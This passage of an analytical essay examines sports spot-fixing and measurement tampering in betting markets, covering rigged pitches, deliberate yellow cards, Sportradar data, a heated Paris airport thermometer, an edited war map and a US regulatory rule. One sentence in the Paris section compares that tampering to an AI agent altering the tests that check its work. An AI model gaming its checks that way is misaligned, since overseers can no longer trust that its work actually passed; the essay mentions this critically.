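Bo Naylor, who caught seven of the 18 pitches, testified that he had seen nothing unusual. Most matched the scouting report, which called for sliders low and away from the batter. Silverberg replied that "a pitch can be both strategically sound and fixed". ABC News' *Ex-Cleveland Guardians catcher Bo Naylor testifies he didn't know gamblers bet* (2026) reports that Naylor didn't know people could bet on single pitches until the case arose, so he had little reason to be suspicious.

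Unusual bets on Ortiz's pitch of 27 June 2025 exposed the scheme. FanDuel, another large sportsbook, flagged them, and MLB began investigating within days. MLB put Ortiz on leave on 3 July and Clase on 28 July, and contacted federal law enforcement. Investigators then traced suspicious bets on Clase's pitches back to May 2023. Because sportsbooks record who bet on what, one alert can lead investigators to earlier fixes that nobody noticed at the time.

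A suspicious pitch and a suspicious betting pattern both raise p, the chance of getting caught, but a fixer has to hide them in different ways. A pitcher can make a deliberate ball less obvious by aiming closer to the strike zone, but the batter is then more likely to swing. Clase seems to have preferred reliability. *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2025) says that he threw many of the pitches in the dirt to ensure they were called balls. Honest pitchers also throw in the dirt, so this made his pitches only slightly more suspicious. Hiding the bets is more expensive, because the simplest way to do it is to bet less, which reduces the winnings.

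It is less clear why the betting on Clase went unnoticed for two years. The bets on Ortiz may have stood out because the gamblers staked $18,000, before the game had started, on one pitch in the third inning. Few other people are likely to have wanted that bet. But the amount of money alone can't explain the difference, since nobody is reported to have raised an alarm when the gamblers won $58,000 on a single Clase pitch in June 2023. They had bet that the pitch would be both slow and a ball, and because such combinations usually pay longer odds, they may have needed only modest stakes.

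The scheme may also have paused. *Witness* (Purdum, 2026) reports a gambler's testimony that the tips stopped when a separate betting scandal, involving baseball star Shohei Ohtani's interpreter, brought more scrutiny. The first indictment cites no pitches between June 2023 and April 2025, although prosecutors later added the October 2024 playoff game. If the gambler was right, a higher perceived p deterred the fixers for a while, even though nobody was investigating them.

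### The $200 cap

MLB and its sportsbook partners responded by capping bets on single pitches at $200 and excluding them from parlays. The cap lowers G, the winnings in the break-even condition. A rigged pitch is still just as easy to throw, needs only one player and does his team very little harm.

A $200 bet at even odds wins $200. The gamblers allegedly staked $18,000 on 27 June, which would take 90 bets at the limit. All 90 would depend on the same pitch, so they would win or lose together, and the winnings from 70 of them would be needed to cover the $14,000 in bribes. The gamblers would have to recruit many more people or place a conspicuous series of identical bets, so the cap may also raise p.

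Without the parlay ban, gamblers could partly get around the cap. Suppose bets on a ball and on a slow pitch each pay even money. A $200 bet on the ball wins $200, but $200 on a parlay of the two wins $600 if the sportsbook simply multiplies the odds, and the same pitcher can deliver both. Adding a bet he doesn't control would give no such advantage on average, though it might make the fixed pitch less noticeable among the gamblers' other bets.

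The cap is weaker against a fix that bettors don't have to pay for. If Clase helped his friends for free in 2023, ten of them betting $200 each could still have won $2,000 on a pitch. The cap also applies only to the sportsbooks that agreed to it, and it still allows bigger bets on larger units, such as a pitcher's total strikeouts. A separate federal rule on event contracts covers prediction markets. Defector doubts that punishing two pitchers will restore trust, because the spread of prop betting has given spectators reason to wonder whether what they are watching is real.

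### Jontay Porter's early exits

One player can also control a measure much broader than a single pitch. Jontay Porter was a reserve for the Toronto Raptors, an NBA basketball team. Sportsbooks took bets on whether his points, rebounds and other statistics would finish above or below set totals. In January 2024 he left a game after about four minutes, citing an eye injury. In March he left another after about three minutes, saying he felt ill. The NBA banned him for life in April 2024, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy that July.

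Porter's statistics covered a whole game, but he could keep them low on his own by not playing. He could not have guaranteed high totals, because his opponents would have tried to stop him. For the same reason, a pitcher can promise a ball more safely than a strike.

As with Clase, the betting was unusual even though the event looked ordinary. Players often leave games because of injury or illness. But according to the NBA, one gambler bet $80,000 on a parlay that would have paid $1.1 million if Porter underperformed in the March game, and the sportsbook froze the bet and never paid it.

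## What suspicious football betting shows

The no-balls at Lord's and the rigged pitches in Cleveland show that an athlete can sell a very small event. But such cases become famous partly because they are unusual, so they don't show how often fixers prefer small events to results. Finding that out requires counting suspected fixes across many matches.

Van Rompuy made such a count for football at the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for research on international law, and found almost no sign of fixing in side markets. His study, published in 2015, is still the strongest evidence against the claim that narrow events are the most open to corruption. Many politicians were already convinced by then that side bets were dangerous. The European Parliament had urged member states to ban them in 2013, and France and Germany had rules against them.

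### Six matches out of 1,468

Sportradar, a company that monitors betting for sports bodies, gave Van Rompuy statistics from its Fraud Detection System. The system raises an alert when odds move strangely, when unusual amounts of money come in or when bookmakers stop taking bets on a match. Breuer and Forrest (2018) outline the statistical method in *The Palgrave Handbook on the Economics of Manipulation in Sport*. A forecasting model calculates what the odds should be as the match goes on, and a large gap between those odds and the real ones flags the match for review.

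Between May 2009 and November 2014, Sportradar judged 1,625 football matches highly suspicious, fewer than 1% of those it monitored. Van Rompuy could identify which markets had suspicious betting for 1,468 of the 1,625 matches. Almost all the suspicious betting was on who would win, the number of goals, or the Asian handicap, which gives the weaker team an imaginary head start in goals. In 883 matches, the betting looked suspicious in all three markets.

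Suspicious betting on side markets, such as cards and corners, appeared in only six matches, or 0.4%. All six also had suspicious betting on at least one main market.

The most common fix was for a team to lose by an agreed margin, which is harder to arrange than a single narrow event. Van Rompuy concluded that it realistically takes several players, the referee or both. But if a team deliberately loses 3–0, the fixers can win bets on the result, the handicap and the goal total.

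### Why fixers choose the harder job

Van Rompuy's explanation is market depth. He measured it with data from Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against each other. Its customers traded £855 million on 120 English Premier League matches between January and April 2014.

| Market | Share of betting | Average per match |
|---|---|---|
| Result and total goals | 86% | £6.1 million |
| Related bets, such as the half-time score | 11.7% | £831,000 |
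| Asian handicap | 0.7% | £52,000 |
| Goalscorers | 1.0% | £68,000 |
| Cards | 0.3% | £23,000 |
| Corners | 0.2% | £17,000 |
| Penalties | 0.03% | £2,400 |

Side bets, the last four rows, attracted about 1.5% of the money. Betfair counts both sides of every bet, so a person who took one side of every card bet on an average match would have staked about £11,500. A £10,000 stake would have been nearly 90% of that, but only about 0.3% of one side of the main markets. The Premier League is one of the most popular competitions to bet on, and across all 2,611 football matches that Betfair covered in October 2014, side bets attracted a smaller share of the money, 0.4%.

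A thin market lowers G and raises p in the break-even condition. In football, these disadvantages seem to outweigh the trouble of recruiting several people for a fix that may not work.

Betfair's figures understate the handicap market, because most of that betting takes place in Asia. Van Rompuy cites a Sportradar estimate that Asian bookmakers handle more than 70% of football betting. Agents there collect bets and pass them up a hierarchy, so fixers can bet anonymously and without limits. Breuer and Forrest summarise Forrest's argument that online betting has increased fixing by making these poorly regulated markets much deeper.

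Market depth may also explain where fixing happens. Of the 1,286 suspicious matches in domestic leagues, 997 were in the top division, although players in lower divisions usually earn less and should be cheaper to bribe. However, Sportradar monitored the third tier and below less systematically, which may account for some of the difference.

A deep market doesn't hide everything. In 38% of the 1,468 matches, bookmakers noticed enough to withdraw some or all of their bets.

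### What the system could miss

Fixers need a side market to bet in, and in October 2014 Betfair offered side bets on only about a tenth of its football matches. Sportradar monitored side markets in few competitions because it thought fixers were unlikely to use them. That reasoning is partly circular, since a company that expects little fixing in side markets will monitor them less and so find less.

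If side markets existed for a tenth of the 1,468 suspicious matches, the six cases make up 4% of about 147 matches. If Sportradar monitored side markets for only a quarter of those, the share rises to 16%. Both corrections rest on guesses, but even 16% is well below the share for the main markets.

A more serious problem is that the data probably leaves out matches in which somebody fixed only a yellow card, and correcting the percentage can't add them back. Sportradar mostly watched the main markets, and one yellow card barely changes a team's chance of winning. The odds on the result should therefore stay about the same, and the system would probably never flag the match. This could also explain why all six matches with suspicious side bets had suspicious main markets too, since those were the matches the system could detect.

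Van Rompuy accepts that a player or referee acting alone may pose a greater risk in side markets than organised crime does, but he argues that such a person could win very little from regulated European bookmakers without getting caught. As an example of spot-fixing, he cites a press report about Matthew Le Tissier, a former Premier League player who admitted to a £10,000 betting scam. The scam became public through his admission rather than through a monitoring system.

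The study is therefore good evidence about syndicates that bet large sums, but weak evidence about a player who gets a yellow card on purpose so that a cousin can win a few thousand pounds.

Even a perfect count of fixes would not show which events are easiest to corrupt, because how often people fix an event also depends on how much they can win and how many opportunities they have. A yellow card could be the easiest thing in football to fix and still attract fewer fixers than the result, because nobody can bet much on it. To measure how easy a fix is, researchers would need to know how many attempts failed and what the successful ones cost, and betting alerts don't include that information.

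### Recent counts

Sportradar's *Integrity in Action 2025* (2026) counts 618 suspicious football matches in 2025, down from 730 the year before. Suspected manipulation of results, margins, scores or goal totals still accounted for 96% of them. The other 4%, about 25 matches, is a mixed category that includes spot-fixing.

The increase from six matches in five and a half years to 25 in one year could reflect more spot-fixing, better detection or both. Sportradar now has a better chance of finding such matches because its system uses machine learning and follows individual accounts at hundreds of bookmakers as well as the odds. In one recent match, accounts that rarely bet on corners placed similar stakes on a corner market within a short time. The main odds did not move, so a system that relied on them would probably have missed the fix.

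In cricket, by contrast, Sportradar found 59 suspicious matches in 2025 and classified 91% of the cases as spot-fixing and 7% as attempts to fix the overall result. Players were suspected of arranging, for example, a minimum number of runs in an over, often with only one or two people involved. Football had ten times as many suspicious matches, but cricket probably had about twice as many suspected spot-fixes.

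Cards and corners are less prominent in football fixing than overs are in cricket, so ease alone does not determine what fixers do. The most likely reason is that cricket has a large betting market that one player can influence. Hawkins explained that a single bad over can shift this market, known as brackets. Manipulating the large markets in football usually takes several players or a referee. But Sportradar warns that it does not monitor every sport in the same way, and it attributes the sharp rise in cricket cases partly to better detection.

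The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA) represents regulated bookmakers. Its *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) gives 300 alerts in 2025, including 110 on football. The total was 29% higher than in 2024, which IBIA links to wider monitoring and better analysis. IBIA reported 70 alerts in the first quarter of 2026 and 76 in the second, with 25 on football in each quarter. Its *Q2 Integrity Report 2026* (2026) breaks these alerts down by sport and country but not by type of bet, so it can't show how many involved spot-fixing.

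Sportradar's count of suspicious football matches in 2025 was more than five times IBIA's count of football alerts. In Brazil, Sportradar flagged 109 matches in 2023 alone, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 32ª Reunião* (2025), which contains the final report of a Senate inquiry into match-fixing. IBIA reported a total of 68 alerts there from 2021 to 2025. The organisations have different data and probably different thresholds, so neither count is a reliable estimate of how much fixing occurs. Few suspicions lead to proof. Sanctions that drew on IBIA's data in 2025 covered 54 matches proven to be corrupt.

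Both organisations also have a commercial interest in how people read the figures. Sportradar's press release, *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026), presents 2025 as progress toward containing match-fixing. Sportradar sells monitoring, so it benefits if customers believe both that fixing is a threat and that monitoring works. IBIA's members would lose business if governments banned side bets. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but independent researchers have little else to use. Van Rompuy's main evidence, for example, came from Sportradar.

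Regulators acknowledge that counts of reported suspicious bets are hard to interpret. Britain's Gambling Commission says the number of reports it receives indicates both underlying risk and vigilance. *MGA Review* (2026), a news article, reports that Malta's gambling regulator thinks a bookmaker may file few reports because strict betting limits reduce the risk. The regulator also found gaps in how bookmakers monitor bets and pass on concerns. A low count can therefore reflect honest sport, strict betting limits or poor monitoring.

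### Yellow cards in Brazil

Criminal cases give some of the detail that alerts lack, including how much players were paid and whether they did what they had agreed to do. In February 2023, prosecutors in the Brazilian state of Goiás launched Operation Penalidade Máxima. It uncovered a scheme that paid players between R$50,000 and R$150,000, roughly $10,000 to $30,000, for acts such as getting a yellow card.

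Bryan García, an Ecuadorian who played for Athletico Paranaense, admitted taking money for a yellow card against Fluminense in September 2022. His club dismissed him, and he became a witness for prosecutors, according to Primicias' *Bryan García cooperará con la justicia en el caso de amaño*. By the time of the Senate report, prosecutors had charged 21 players, and football's sports court had imposed bans of 360 to 720 days.

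Paying a player doesn't guarantee that the event will happen. Investigators said that one midfielder, Romário, agreed to take part in a fix, received an advance and then backed out. O Popular reports that some of the money reached him through the account of another player, Gabriel Domingos, who was not accused of fixing anything. The gamblers would also struggle to recover bribes this large from single bets on a card, so they would need many accounts, or bets that combined several cards at long odds.

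The best-known Brazilian suspect is accused of helping relatives rather than a syndicate. Police allege that Bruno Henrique, a forward for Flamengo, deliberately got a yellow card against Santos on 1 November 2023 to benefit relatives who had bet on it. According to Máquina do Esporte, investigators say the relatives staked the maximum allowed on several betting sites. Bookmakers noticed a surge in bets on the card. Placar's *Caso Bruno Henrique* explains that IBIA and Sportradar then warned the Brazilian football federation, which worked with the federal police. The low limits kept each bet small, but reaching them on several sites probably made the betting easier to spot.

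In September 2025, a sports court suspended Bruno Henrique for 12 matches and fined him R$60,000 for unethical conduct. It cleared him of deliberate manipulation, according to Inside World Football's *Flamengo’s Bruno Henrique handed 12-match ethics ban but still faces court*. He still faced criminal charges.

Then, in December, Brazil's Supreme Court made bought yellow cards harder to prosecute when it ruled on a separate case, from Goiás. Polícia Civil de Santa Catarina's *Retrospectiva da jurisprudência do STF* (2026) summarises the ruling as holding that deliberately getting a card for an improper reward is not a crime under the country's sports law unless it has a demonstrated, concrete potential to change the competition's result. The weak coupling between a card and the result already made cards cheap to fix, and under this ruling it also lowers the expected penalty, pF.

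Prosecutors may also be able to use fraud law. The same month, Correio da Manhã's *Por que Bruno Henrique é julgado pela justiça do DF* (2025) reported that a court in Brasília had ruled that Bruno Henrique must face a fraud charge as well. Fraud concerns the money bookmakers lost, so presumably it doesn't matter whether the card could have affected the match.

### Yellow cards in Australia

Australian prosecutors did not have to show that a match result had changed. Ulises Davila, captain of Sydney's Macarthur FC, pleaded guilty to facilitating and engaging in conduct that corrupts the betting outcome of an event. He had worked with a Colombian known as "J Col" on attempts to fix yellow cards in five matches. Shepparton News reports that a magistrate fined him A$11,000 but accepted that he had not affected the score of any match.

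Davila paid two teammates, Clayton Lewis and Kearyn Baccus, A$10,000 each to get yellow cards. Before a match in December 2023, gamblers placed 50 suspicious bets on Macarthur receiving at least four cards. If Davila and both teammates each got one, the bets would still have needed a fourth. The bets paid out more than A$200,000, about ten times the teammates' combined A$20,000. There is no evidence that Davila received money from the syndicate.

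All the suspicious betting took place outside Australia, mostly in South America. Police in New South Wales learned of it from the British gambling regulator, which had noticed unusual bets on Macarthur's cards, according to RNZ's *Former All White Clayton Lewis to be sentenced in A-League match-fixing case* (2025). An Australian ban on card betting would not have stopped these gamblers, which supports Van Rompuy's objection that people can place banned bets elsewhere. But the size of the payouts suggests that some side markets are deeper than those he measured on Betfair.

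Riku Danzaki's fraud was closer to what Van Rompuy expected of a player acting for himself. Danzaki, a midfielder for Western United in Melbourne, told his friend Yuta Hirayama when he would try to get a yellow card. AAP reports that Hirayama bet on it in the "player to be booked" market and that they agreed Danzaki would keep 70% of the winnings. Woods reports in *Former A-League player blames $16k fraud on late pay* that the fraud earned Danzaki about A$16,000 and Hirayama about A$5,200 over three matches in April and May 2025.

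A player trying to get a yellow card still depends on the referee. Against Auckland on 3 May, Danzaki twice kicked opponents in reckless tackles, but the referee didn't show him a card. The coach then took him off. His replacement got a yellow card and the bookmaker Sportsbet paid out, so the pair made about A$10,000 even though the fix had failed. A bowler who oversteps also needs the umpire to call the no-ball, but that decision is much more predictable than a referee's view of a bad tackle.

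Danzaki's lawyer, seeking a lighter sentence, said that Western United had been paying its players late and that Danzaki had a newborn child to support. This fits Forrest's view that players will be less willing to sell fixes if the sports industry respects their rights. If true, it would also help explain why Danzaki risked his career for so little. Football Australia banned him for seven years, and Lewis and Baccus for at least four, according to Harrington's *Football Australia hands down bans over spot-fixing*.

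Danzaki and Hirayama had already won money on three matches when they were caught trying to place a large bet on a match on 22 May. Tabcorp, another bookmaker, refused the bet because the stake was too high for a bet on one player, and reported it to the police. A smaller bet might not have raised suspicion.

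## The Paris airport thermometer, April 2026

The bowlers at Lord's overstepped and Clase's pitches missed the strike zone. Players corrupted these events, and officials recorded them correctly. In Paris in April 2026, somebody seems to have corrupted the record without changing the event.

Polymarket is a prediction market where people can bet on events such as a city's highest temperature on a given day. Each whole degree has its own contract, which pays $1 if that is the day's high, so a price of 5 cents means traders give it roughly a 5% chance. The Paris contracts depended on one weather station, which the national weather service, Météo-France, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's data, the winning temperature for 6 April was the highest that the station recorded that day, as shown on Weather Underground.

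### Two warm evenings

The station's temperature jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each jump set the station's high for the day. On 15 April the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time.

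Accounts of the first jump are less detailed. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report a new high of 22°C at around 7 p.m., after an afternoon that averaged 18°C. Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, dates the second jump to 19 April. This is probably a mistake, because that is the day Polymarket stopped using the station.

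In the best-known bet, on the second day, an anonymous trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Insurance Journal describes this as a bet that 18°C would not be the day's high. The payout implies that the market gave the bet about a 0.55% chance of winning. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports other successful bets.

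| Date | Bet on the day's high | Stake | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 21°C | $735 | Won nearly $14,000 | DL News |
| 6 April | Not 18°C | Not given | Won $2,200 | DL News |
| 6 April | 22°C | Not given | Won $14,000 | Kennedy and colleagues |
| 6 April | Above 21°C | Not given | Won almost €30,000 | Mealha |
| 15 April | Not 18°C | $119 | Won $21,398 | NPR, Insurance Journal |
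| 15 April | 22°C | $500 | Paid more than $3,000 | DL News |

Some of these rows probably describe the same bet. Mealha's much larger figure may be the sum of the main winnings from both days, about $35,000.

This evidence doesn't show that any of these traders tampered with the sensor. The trader who turned $500 into $3,000 got odds of only about one in six, so they may have bet early, when the forecast was uncertain, or after seeing the reading start to climb. The $119 bet looks more suspicious. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that it was 20 times larger than the trader's typical wager, and the trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

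### The complaint and the hair dryer

Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then complained to the airport police that somebody had tampered with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that the complaint rested partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but didn't say what they were. These findings are the best evidence of tampering because they don't depend on who won money.

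The popular story that somebody used a hair dryer is unverified. It came from online forums, where people also suggested a lighter. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who used to work at Météo-France, told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough. The fall in humidity fits this explanation, since heating air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. But any heat source would have that effect, and so might a false temperature reading if the station uses temperature to calculate humidity. Mealha reports that investigators were considering both physical and digital interference.

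The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to a national police office for cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. In July, ANJ still said only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". Polymarket (2026) said on 22 July that it was in dialogue with the cybercrime unit. Neither ANJ nor Polymarket named a suspect in these statements.

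Finding one may be difficult. American sportsbooks could link the Cleveland bets to named customers, but ANJ said the Paris case showed that Polymarket did not verify its French and European users' identities. The site had officially blocked trading from France since November 2024, but people got around the block. On 16 July ANJ ordered French internet providers to block the whole website. Polymarket plans to challenge the order.

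### A broad event measured narrowly

Nobody can warm a whole city by four degrees to win a bet, and gamblers once thought this made weather betting safe. In *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), the historian Jamie Pietruska quotes a newspaper's claim that there was "no opportunity for cheating" in the rain betting of late 19th-century India, because no one could make it rain.

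Cheats tried to falsify the measurements instead. In 1871 the *New York Times* reported that speculators sometimes blocked the pipes of rain gauges. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed. Others in St. Louis altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers, so the Weather Bureau asked editors to reject any report with erasures.

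The size of an event is therefore a poor guide to how safe a bet on it is from tampering. A day's weather in Paris is a far broader event than a pitch, but the bet depended on a single thermometer. An AI agent that alters the tests meant to check its work is also tampering with the measurement instead of improving the result.

Corrupting the measurement removes most of the costs in the break-even condition. One person with a heat source would need no accomplice, so kB is zero. L is also zero, because that person has no match to lose and no win bonus to give up. Only the expected penalty, pF, remains. At the odds of the $119 bet, someone who succeeded only once in 180 attempts would still have broken even, leaving aside the risk of punishment.

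Although false readings don't change the weather, they could have done much more serious harm to people who relied on them for something other than betting. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's readings for takeoffs and to choose runways and space aircraft, and Hallali warned that errors in the readings can be dangerous.

The winnings were small compared with the roughly $1.4 million that people bet on the two days' contracts. A trader can only buy as many long-shot contracts as others are willing to sell, so the total amount bet overstates how much a tamperer could have won.

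### Why a maximum is fragile

Suppose five stations around a city all read 18°C, and somebody heats one of them to 22°C. The maximum rises to 22°C and the mean to 18.8°C, but the median, the middle reading when they are put in order, stays at 18°C.

| What the tamperer does | Maximum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Heats one station to 22°C | 22 | 18.8 | 18 |
| Heats one station to 38°C | 38 | 22 | 18 |
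| Heats three stations to 22°C | 22 | 20.4 | 22 |

One false reading is enough to set the maximum. It can also move the mean by any amount, but a large shift would need a reading so extreme that people would probably notice. To raise the median, the tamperer has to reach three of the five stations, which increases k, the number of people needed, or at least the amount of travelling.

The Paris bets depended on the daily high at one station, which is the highest of that day's readings. If a station takes a reading every half hour, it produces 48 a day. Raising one of them by four degrees adds less than 0.1 degrees to the day's mean, but it can raise the high by up to four degrees. Correct readings later in the day can't bring the high back down.

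Evening is a good time to tamper. The real high has usually passed, so the tamperer knows what temperature to exceed. Other traders think the result is settled, so they sell the remaining outcomes for almost nothing. A bet against 18°C also leaves plenty of room for error, because it wins at any higher whole degree.

Lowering a daily high would be much harder than raising it, since someone would have to keep the sensor cool throughout the warmest part of the day. Similarly, Jontay Porter could guarantee only low totals in his statistics.

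A median filters out a real hot spot as readily as a false one, so it can't settle a bet on the highest temperature anywhere in the city. It also offers little protection if all five readings reach the market through one website, because anyone who can alter the website can change all of them.

### How other stations exposed the readings

A high of 22°C is believable for Paris in April, but the jump was suspicious because only one station recorded it. Bubblemaps found no sign of it at any other station in the area, and Hallali said it was "absent from every neighbouring observation". Air warm enough to raise the temperature at one station by five degrees should also have affected some nearby stations.

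People outside Météo-France did much of this checking. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, reported both jumps to the agency. Hallali's firm certifies data for parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement passes a set level and doesn't require proof of loss. He noticed because his clients at the airport depended on the same station as the gamblers.

Comparing readings works here because several instruments can measure nearly the same thing. It would not have exposed Clase, because a second camera would only have confirmed that his pitch was a ball. When the event itself is fixed, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as odd betting, messages or a confession.

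The comparison came too late to affect the payouts. Infoclimat's members spotted the first jump the same evening, but Polymarket was still using the station nine days later. Mealha reports that Polymarket did not cancel the contracts or refund the losing bets, although it had delayed settling other markets while it clarified the rules.

### A new airport, the same rule

On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a station at another airport, Le Bourget. Struct shows that by June its rules also barred settling a bet until Weather Underground had published the next day's first reading. Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7?* includes the August rules, which specify which of two figures on the website counts if they differ.

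These rules make it clearer which number decides the bet, but that number is still the highest reading from a single station. Heating the sensor would presumably work at Le Bourget too, if somebody could get close enough. Requiring nearby stations to agree within a few degrees, and delaying payment when they don't, would guard against tampering more directly.

Kalshi, a rival exchange whose climate and weather bets were on course for $1.1 billion a year, announced in August that it would use data from The Weather Company to verify the outcomes of some weather bets. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, says insider trading is nearly impossible in such markets because people have very little control over the weather. But the Paris case showed that people can influence the measurement. How much the arrangement helps will depend on whether The Weather Company checks each station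 against others.

### The edited war map

Five months before the Paris jumps, a false entry on a map decided a Polymarket bet about the war in Ukraine. Traders were betting on whether Russia would capture a road intersection in the town of Myrnohrad by the end of 15 November 2025. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, publishes an interactive map of the front line. According to the rules on Struct, the bet would pay out if any part of the intersection was shaded red on that map.

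Shortly before the bet was settled, the map showed a Russian advance through the intersection. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that nothing else indicated such an advance, and that some gamblers stood to profit by up to 33,000%. The advance was gone from the map by the next morning, and 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that it disappeared only after the bet was settled.

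The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirmed that somebody had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised for it, without mentioning betting. The next day ISW removed a researcher's name from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him, but ISW did not confirm this. ISW has not said publicly who made the edit or why, so the main evidence linking the edit to the bet is its timing.

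A gambler could not have got Russia's army to take the intersection, but one person with access to the map could colour it red. The rule also worked like a maximum, because once the map showed the intersection as captured, any later loss of control didn't count. A false advance therefore had to last only until the bet was settled.

The rules said that "temporary glitches or errors in the map" would not count, but Polymarket paid the winners anyway. Such an exception helps only if someone checks for errors before the market pays out. The rules also named a second map, DeepStateMap, but only as a backup in case ISW's became unavailable. If the rules had required both maps to agree, altering one would not have been enough.

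ISW told 404 Media that it strongly objected to gamblers using its maps. It has since added a notice that appears while staff are editing the map and another that appears when the day's changes are final. If a market paid out only after the second notice, ISW would have time to remove a false edit first.

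## The US rule separating game results from single plays

The Paris and Myrnohrad bets went wrong because one person could alter the data used to settle them. In 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the United States, addressed bets where one person can decide the event itself. It proposed treating contracts on whole games more favourably than contracts on single plays, which would make how narrow an event is part of a legal test.

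Contracts traded on prediction markets are called event contracts. US law treats many of them as derivatives, which the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) defines as financial contracts whose value derives from underlying assets or variables, such as the price of wheat.

The CFTC, which oversees wheat futures, therefore also oversees contracts on baseball. The states license sportsbooks, so the CFTC's rule doesn't apply to bets like those on Clase's pitches. The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), puts trading on registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion in 2025. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, cites the final rule's figures for December 2025, when 1.55 million accounts traded about $6 billion of sports contracts.

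### From advisory to final rule

Exchanges must not list contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation", as the law firm Willkie explains. This duty covers contracts on any subject, and each exchange must check its own.

In March 2026 CFTC staff published an advisory on how this duty applies to sport. O'Boyle's *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions Of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk* (2026) reports that the staff warned about contracts that depend on one person or a small group. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026) quotes the advisory's examples, which include injuries, unsportsmanlike conduct, fights and officiating. The advisory encouraged exchanges to consider whether some sports contracts were easier to manipulate than others, but it did not ban any.

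The CFTC can also block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In May 2024 it proposed to treat all such contracts as contrary to the public interest. It withdrew that plan in February 2026 under a new chairman, Michael Selig. Under the June proposal, which covers sport under gaming, the CFTC would weigh factors including manipulation instead of banning these contracts automatically. The CFTC stressed that this review is separate from the exchange's own duty, so a contract can pass one test and fail the other.

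The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) notes that the press release gave no details of the rule's provisions. According to Gayed, the rule takes effect 60 days after official publication and keeps a two-step review. The CFTC first asks whether the contract settles on something that happens within one of the listed activities. If so, it considers whether the contract is contrary to the public interest.

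The June proposal had the same structure, so the framework seems to have survived the consultation despite fierce opposition from gaming and financial interests (Marquez, 2026, *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue*). The earlier change, from a ban to a case-by-case test, was larger. The proposal described the categories of sports contract in detail, but the final rule may word or weigh them differently.

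### Where the line falls

Under the proposal, a contract is unlikely to be contrary to the public interest if it settles on a final score, a points difference, a win or loss, progress in a tournament, or the statistics of a player or team over a game or season. A contract that settles solely on a "discrete action, event, or occurrence" is likely to be contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's examples include the type of play a team calls, the type or outcome of a particular pitch, the outcome of a particular shot, and whether a named player commits a particular foul. Contracts on injuries, officiating decisions and fights are also likely to be contrary to the public interest.

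If an American exchange offered the sports bets from earlier cases, the proposal would probably sort them like this:

| Contract | Likely view | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A no-ball by a named bowler | Unfavourable | One player's act and an umpire's call |
| A single pitch | Unfavourable | The proposal names it |
| A yellow card for a named player | Unfavourable | One player's foul and a referee's decision |
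| Runs in a few overs of cricket | Unclear | A team total, but over a short period |
| Jontay Porter's totals in one game | Favourable | Individual statistics over a game |
| The result or goal total of a football match | Favourable | An overall outcome |

The unclear case matters because cricket fixers have used it and because the proposal's categories leave a gap between a single action and a whole game.

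The CFTC draws a similar line for crime. It would probably block a contract on a specific criminal act, because the contract could give somebody a reason to commit it. It is less concerned about a contract on an area's crime rate over an extended period, which could be useful to insurers.

The test also considers factors other than size. A contract on the final score of a high-school game is likely to be against the public interest, because school sport has weaker governing bodies, less reliable data and many people with inside information. Publicly reported or league-verified data counts in a contract's favour, though this might not have stopped the tampering in Paris, where the airport reading was public. Weather isn't one of the listed activities, so an American weather contract would be subject only to the exchange's general duty.

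### Control, inside information and useful prices

The CFTC's main objection to contracts on single plays is that "a single player or team coaching staff member can determine the settlement outcome". In the break-even condition, this means that k, the number of accomplices the fixer needs, is 1, and q, the chance of success, is often high. The accomplice doesn't need complete control over the play. A basketball player who can't guarantee making a shot can still miss on purpose, which is enough for someone betting on a miss.

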